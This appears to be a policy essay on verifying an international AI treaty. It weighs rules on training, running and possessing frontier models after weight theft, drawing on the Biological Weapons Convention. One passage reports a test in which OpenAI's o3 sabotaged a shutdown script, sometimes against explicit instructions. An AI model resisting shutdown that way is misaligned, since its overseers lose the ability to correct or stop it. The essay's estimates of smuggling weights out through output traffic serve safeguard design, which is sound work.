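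| Workload | Power | Prospects of finding an undeclared site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 instances of the hypothetical model | 20 to 50 megawatts | Good |
| 100,000 instances of DeepSeek's model | 0.7 to 1.9 megawatts | Doubtful |
| 1,000 instances of the hypothetical model | 0.2 to 0.5 megawatts | Poor |
| 1,000 instances of DeepSeek's model | 10 to 20 kilowatts | No outward sign |

A limit on running models is therefore enforceable against a hidden national workforce only if the model takes a lot of compute to run. Better algorithms and chips will move every workload in the table towards the bottom rows.

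Counting chips from the supply side helps somewhat. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the others to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those chips were similar to H100s, they could run two to five million instances of the hypothetical model, though most are presumably doing ordinary work for owners who haven't been asked about them.

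Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that much of their analysis rests on thin evidence. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single piece of open research, which shows that sites of that size can be detected but doesn't rule out detecting smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites with unpublished methods. MIRI's team independently reached similar estimates, judging that sites of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find and that it is unclear whether sites of 1,000 are.

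For small sites, the best remaining sources are people. Scher considers whistleblowers and traditional intelligence probably the most effective way to find secret projects. He points to the American securities regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any party can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another party's territory, and the inspected party has no right to refuse. No party has ever demanded such an inspection.

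Smaller projects have fewer potential informants. A data centre with 10,000 chips needs builders, electricians and technicians, any of whom might reveal the project. Running a stolen model on sixteen chips might take only a handful of people, and the agency that employs them would have picked them for their discretion.

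## What a possession limit costs and what other rules could do instead

Inspectors would probably never find a hidden copy of a frontier model. The case for a possession limit therefore depends on how much it would burden the parties that obey it, and on whether a less burdensome rule would serve them as well after a theft.

### What the parties would give up

Scher and colleagues concede that their draft would forgo useful AI capabilities, open some paths to authoritarian abuse, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and cost industry and financial markets money. They accept this because they think a race to superintelligence is worse. Their draft still lets owners run the models they already have, but a possession limit would take some of those away too.

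The size of that loss depends on where the parties set the limit. A limit at the level of the best open-weight model, which is about as low as a workable limit can go, would set customers of closed models back roughly three months. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would remove most of the strong commercial models now in use.

In January 2025, a cheap and capable model from DeepSeek took about $589 billion off Nvidia's market value in one trading day, a record loss, as Dodge and Hochberg (2026) recall in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Investors feared that AI might need fewer chips. An order to delete the industry's best products would worry them more.

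Checking what a state runs also takes far more access than checking what it trains. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, note that the IAEA's inspections apply largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted anything as invasive. That is slightly too strong, since American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases for years, though they counted warheads and did not monitor what the other side's computers were running.

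Emery-Xu and colleagues add that states resist listing their cyber weapons because "an enumerated digital arsenal is a compromised arsenal". A model that an intelligence agency uses to find software flaws presents the same problem, because inspectors who could read the model's answers would learn which flaws the agency had found.

A possession limit would also hinder safety research, because some dangerous behaviour appears only in more capable models. Dodge and Hochberg cite a test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Researchers could not study this behaviour in a model too weak to edit the script. Defenders also use strong models to find security flaws. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

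The leading state would lose the most from a possession limit. On November 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and the only obvious substitute for a frontier model is another frontier model.

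A deleted model can be retrained, though. A company that kept its code and data could train the hypothetical 10^26 FLOP model again in about a month with 100,000 H100s, or nearly four months with 25,000, and would then need time for post-training. An honest party that caught a rival cheating would therefore be some months behind, if the agreement had let it keep its chips, and the rival might make good use of that time. Retraining also limits what deletion achieves, because a party that left the agreement could rebuild its models just as fast.

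### What a ban would add after a theft

International law does not clearly prohibit spying in peacetime. If a foreign intelligence service steals model weights from a country's companies, their government can protest, expel diplomats or impose its own sanctions, but it would struggle to show that the other state legally owes it anything.

Under a possession limit, a state that kept a stolen copy would be in continuing breach of a treaty. The general rules on state responsibility, which the United Nations' International Law Commission set out in 2001, would then let the victim demand that the thief end the breach and repair the harm. If the thief refused, the victim could suspend some of its own obligations in proportion. The useful demands are that the thief delete the weights and allow access to the computers that held them. Asking for the file back would achieve little, since the thief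 could keep another copy.

An acquisition ban would give the victim the same remedies, although the victim would have to prove when the copy arrived. This overlap in remedies is the main reason to doubt that theft justifies a full possession limit.

The parties could agree on penalties in advance. MIRI describes escalating penalties for projects that move toward superintelligence, starting with sanctions, then cyber operations, then seizing or disabling hardware. An agreement could use sanctions against the theft of model weights. MIRI's draft also forbids parties and their people from funding, hosting or equipping banned research anywhere in the world. A similar rule for weights would bar a cloud company from hosting a stolen model or an investor from backing a service built on one. MIRI cites North Korea as a precedent, but North Korea still has its nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions.

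A possession ban also reduces what a thief can gain. Under a training limit alone, a state could run a stolen model openly, sell access to it and use it in every ministry. If possession were illegal, each additional user might expose the breach. That risk would matter a lot to a government that wanted the model for its economy, but much less to an intelligence service, which hides its tools anyway.

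Fewer holders would also mean fewer targets for thieves. Suppose, for illustration, that ten companies each have a 5 per cent chance of losing a frontier model's weights in any year, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft in five years is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 per cent. If one guarded site held all the models at the same annual risk, the chance would be 23 per cent. Even if thieves tried harder and the site's annual risk rose to 20 per cent, the chance would be 67 per cent. But a single theft from that site might take every model.

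### A ban without inspectors

Dodge and Hochberg argue that an AI treaty would restrain only those who comply. American institutions would enforce it on American companies, they write, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not comply. They also argue that past treaties stopped the United States from learning about the weapons those treaties covered, while a cheating rival kept learning. They consider AI especially unsuited to arms control because one model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory".

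Their evidence that China would cheat comes mainly from trade disputes, but their general point does not depend on China. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a good historical test of it. Parties to the Convention promise never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins without a peaceful justification. The Convention gave them nine months to destroy what they had, but it set up no inspectorate. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

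The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale. Around the time the treaty took effect in 1975, the Soviet government was building up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian drug industry. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and for years some Western scientists found this plausible.

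The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and had destroyed its stocks by 1973, so for most of two decades the ban restrained only one side. Even on that side, a Senate inquiry learned in 1975 that CIA officers had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin after President Nixon ordered toxin stocks destroyed. It would be easier to keep a model's weights after such an order than to keep a vial of toxin.

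The ban still had effects. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. Because Moscow had signed a treaty banning such work, the British and American governments could demand an explanation, and in January 1991 their experts visited four of the laboratories. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths and ordered an end to the programme. Moscow never claimed a right to the weapons. It also never opened its military laboratories to foreign visitors, so nobody outside Russia knows how completely the programme ended.

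The Convention also changed the law in countries that had no such programme. A 1990 American law, for example, made it a crime to possess a biological agent for use as a weapon. Nearly every country has now joined the Convention, and no government claims a right to these weapons.

Finke takes a similar view of AI agreements. Where no party can force another to stop, he expects parties to comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations, and he thinks reputation matters more if trade with other countries remains valuable. The Soviet case fits this view but also shows its weakness, because Moscow's reputation suffered almost no damage until a defector supplied good evidence.

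Secrecy also made Soviet officials distrust the Americans. Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior Biopreparat manager, believed the Americans were cheating too until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons programme. A possession limit without inspectors would leave each government with the same suspicion, and an official who assumes the rival has kept its best model has an excuse to keep one too.

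A possession limit looks less promising for model weights than for biological weapons. The Soviet biological weapons programme needed tens of thousands of workers, and even so, about fifteen years passed before one who knew enough defected. A handful of people could keep a secret model. Countries may also have more reason to keep one. A secret biological weapon cannot deter anyone, and a country that used it would face retaliation, so it has little value until a major war. A secret model can be useful every day, for instance to search a rival's software for flaws.

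The United States could also safely keep its promise to give up biological weapons because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A state that gave up its frontier models would have only its ability to train new ones to fall back on. A ban on possession alone is therefore a much bigger risk for an honest government than the Biological Weapons Convention was, even though the ban would still be useful if another party broke the agreement.

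### Research exemptions and joint custody

Letting scientists keep working on strong models would reduce some of the drawbacks of a possession limit. The Biological Weapons Convention exempts work based on its purpose, allowing parties to hold agents for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". In 2001 American journalists reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts. Officials called both projects defensive, but critics replied that the United States would have called them violations if another country had done the same.

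A purpose test would work even worse for models. A laboratory studying how a model evades shutdown may need to train a version that is better at it, and a government could justify keeping its models simply by opening a safety institute.

The smallpox rules instead exempt two named laboratories. Such an exemption is easier to check, but it can last indefinitely. WHO members planned to destroy the remaining virus in June 1999 but have postponed doing so ever since, partly so that scientists could finish work on drugs and vaccines.

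Joint custody could serve as the research exemption, with scientists from both countries working at the guarded site. They could examine the weights, train copies and test them, but take only their results home. A site with 1,000 H100s could run about 62 copies of the hypothetical model at once. At $2.50 per chip-hour, renting that many chips would cost about $22 million a year, a small expense for two large governments.

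Researchers send out far less data than a commercial service does. If the site let out only 100 megabytes a day, smuggling out a one-terabyte model over the network would take about 27 years. Guards would still have to search people for drives.

Custody of a model with many customers would be much harder. At 20 tokens a second and about four bytes a token, 100,000 instances would produce some 690 gigabytes of text a day. That is enough outgoing traffic to hide the whole model in about a day and a half, unless inspectors reran samples of the answers to catch smuggling. The instances would also need 20,000 to 50,000 H100s, so foreign guards would have to move into one of the owner's main data centres. Customers could keep their service, but they would have to accept a rival government's staff in the building.

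Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss a larger version of this idea, an international monopoly, in which one organisation controls the most advanced AI. They think it would need less invasive monitoring than limits on every state, but might sacrifice national sovereignty. Joint custody has the same tradeoff on a smaller scale. Inspectors would concentrate on a few guarded sites, but the owner could no longer use its own model without another government's consent.

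That loss of control could lead to cheating. Finke warns that violations are more likely when an agreement preserves too little sovereignty, and he recommends letting any party withdraw after four months' notice. A custody agreement could let owners reclaim their models on the same terms. It would also need an exception for jointly held keys, which the draft clause on possession lacks.

### Five packages compared

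A party worried about theft could choose a training limit alone or a training limit with one of four added rules. No one cited in the table's evidence has ranked all five options, so the entries are inferences from that evidence.

| Package | Reach over stolen weights | Ease of checking | Cost to parties that comply | Washington and Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit alone | None until the thief trains the copy further | Good for large runs | No larger models, but existing ones stay in use | Washington opposes it, Beijing fears staying second |
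| With an acquisition ban | Makes the theft a breach | Poor, depends on leaks and spies | Very low | Easiest addition for both, if it covers only copied files |
| With a running limit | Covers large-scale use, misses one copy on sixteen chips | Fair at large known sites, poor elsewhere | Foreign monitoring of commercial services | Difficult for both |
| With a full possession limit | Covers every copy in law, few in practice | Very poor for stored files | Highest, unless custody replaces deletion | Least likely |
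| With binding security duties | Makes theft harder, does nothing about a copy already taken | Fairly good at declared sites | Security spending and slower work | Possible, if published models are exempt |

No package of rules would be easy to sign in December 2026. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said his government opposed "anything to control and stifle SI [super intelligence]" (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

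American voters are less hostile to restraint than their president. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly (cited in josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). This helps the case for a training limit more than the case for a possession limit, because someone who wants slower progress may still want to keep the model they use at work.

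In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) describes a warning from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's rise. She wants to keep the talks separate from the economic contest. Salib and Goldstein recommend nearly the opposite, that Washington use "the threat of throttling" to bring China to a mutual deal. A threat may get China to negotiate, but it would also confirm the suspicion Thorbecke describes.

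An acquisition ban requires the least from both governments. *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (Global Times, 2026) reports that when American agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation in September, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that China's progress came from self-reliance. A government that takes this position can promise not to steal weights without admitting anything. It would be much less willing to sign a ban that covered distillation, so drafters should limit the first version to copied weight files. Washington would have to forbid its own spies to take Chinese weights, but they have less to gain from those weights while American models are ahead.

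This kind of rule also has the best precedent. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a non-proliferation regime with norms of use is the only multilateral option with a strong historical record for powerful military technologies, and an acquisition ban is close to such a regime. They warn that it may work less well for AI than it has for nuclear weapons, and they do not choose among their options.

Limits on running models would affect the United States and China differently because the United States has far more chips. An equal cap would constrain the United States first, while a cap in proportion to existing stocks would make its advantage permanent. Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while trying to build their own, and that they were "probably many years behind". China would have little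 reason to accept a proportional cap while trying to close that gap.

Every country already has a reason to guard its own models, but it is also exposed to other countries' poor security. If criminals copied a dangerous model from a badly protected company in China, Americans could be the victims, and the reverse is also true. A treaty could set a common minimum security standard and let inspectors check it at known sites, though neither government would want to show the other exactly how its defences work.

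A duty to keep weights secret would also conflict with open release. If it applied to every strong model, it would effectively ban publishing their weights. This would mainly affect Chinese companies, which release most of the best open-weight models. Exempting published models would avoid this conflict, but people could still obtain strong models the easiest way, by downloading them.

Security duties make theft less likely, and an acquisition ban gives the victim a remedy if a model is stolen anyway. Together they would be far less burdensome than a possession limit, and no company would have to delete a product. They would do nothing about a lawful holder that misuses its own model, or about a model so dangerous that nobody should run it.

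For that last kind of model, the benefits of a possession limit outweigh its drawbacks, and the parties could apply it only to a short list of models that fail agreed tests. They would need to agree on the rule before anyone finished training such a model, because a government that already had one and doubted that its rivals would delete theirs would have a strong reason to keep it.
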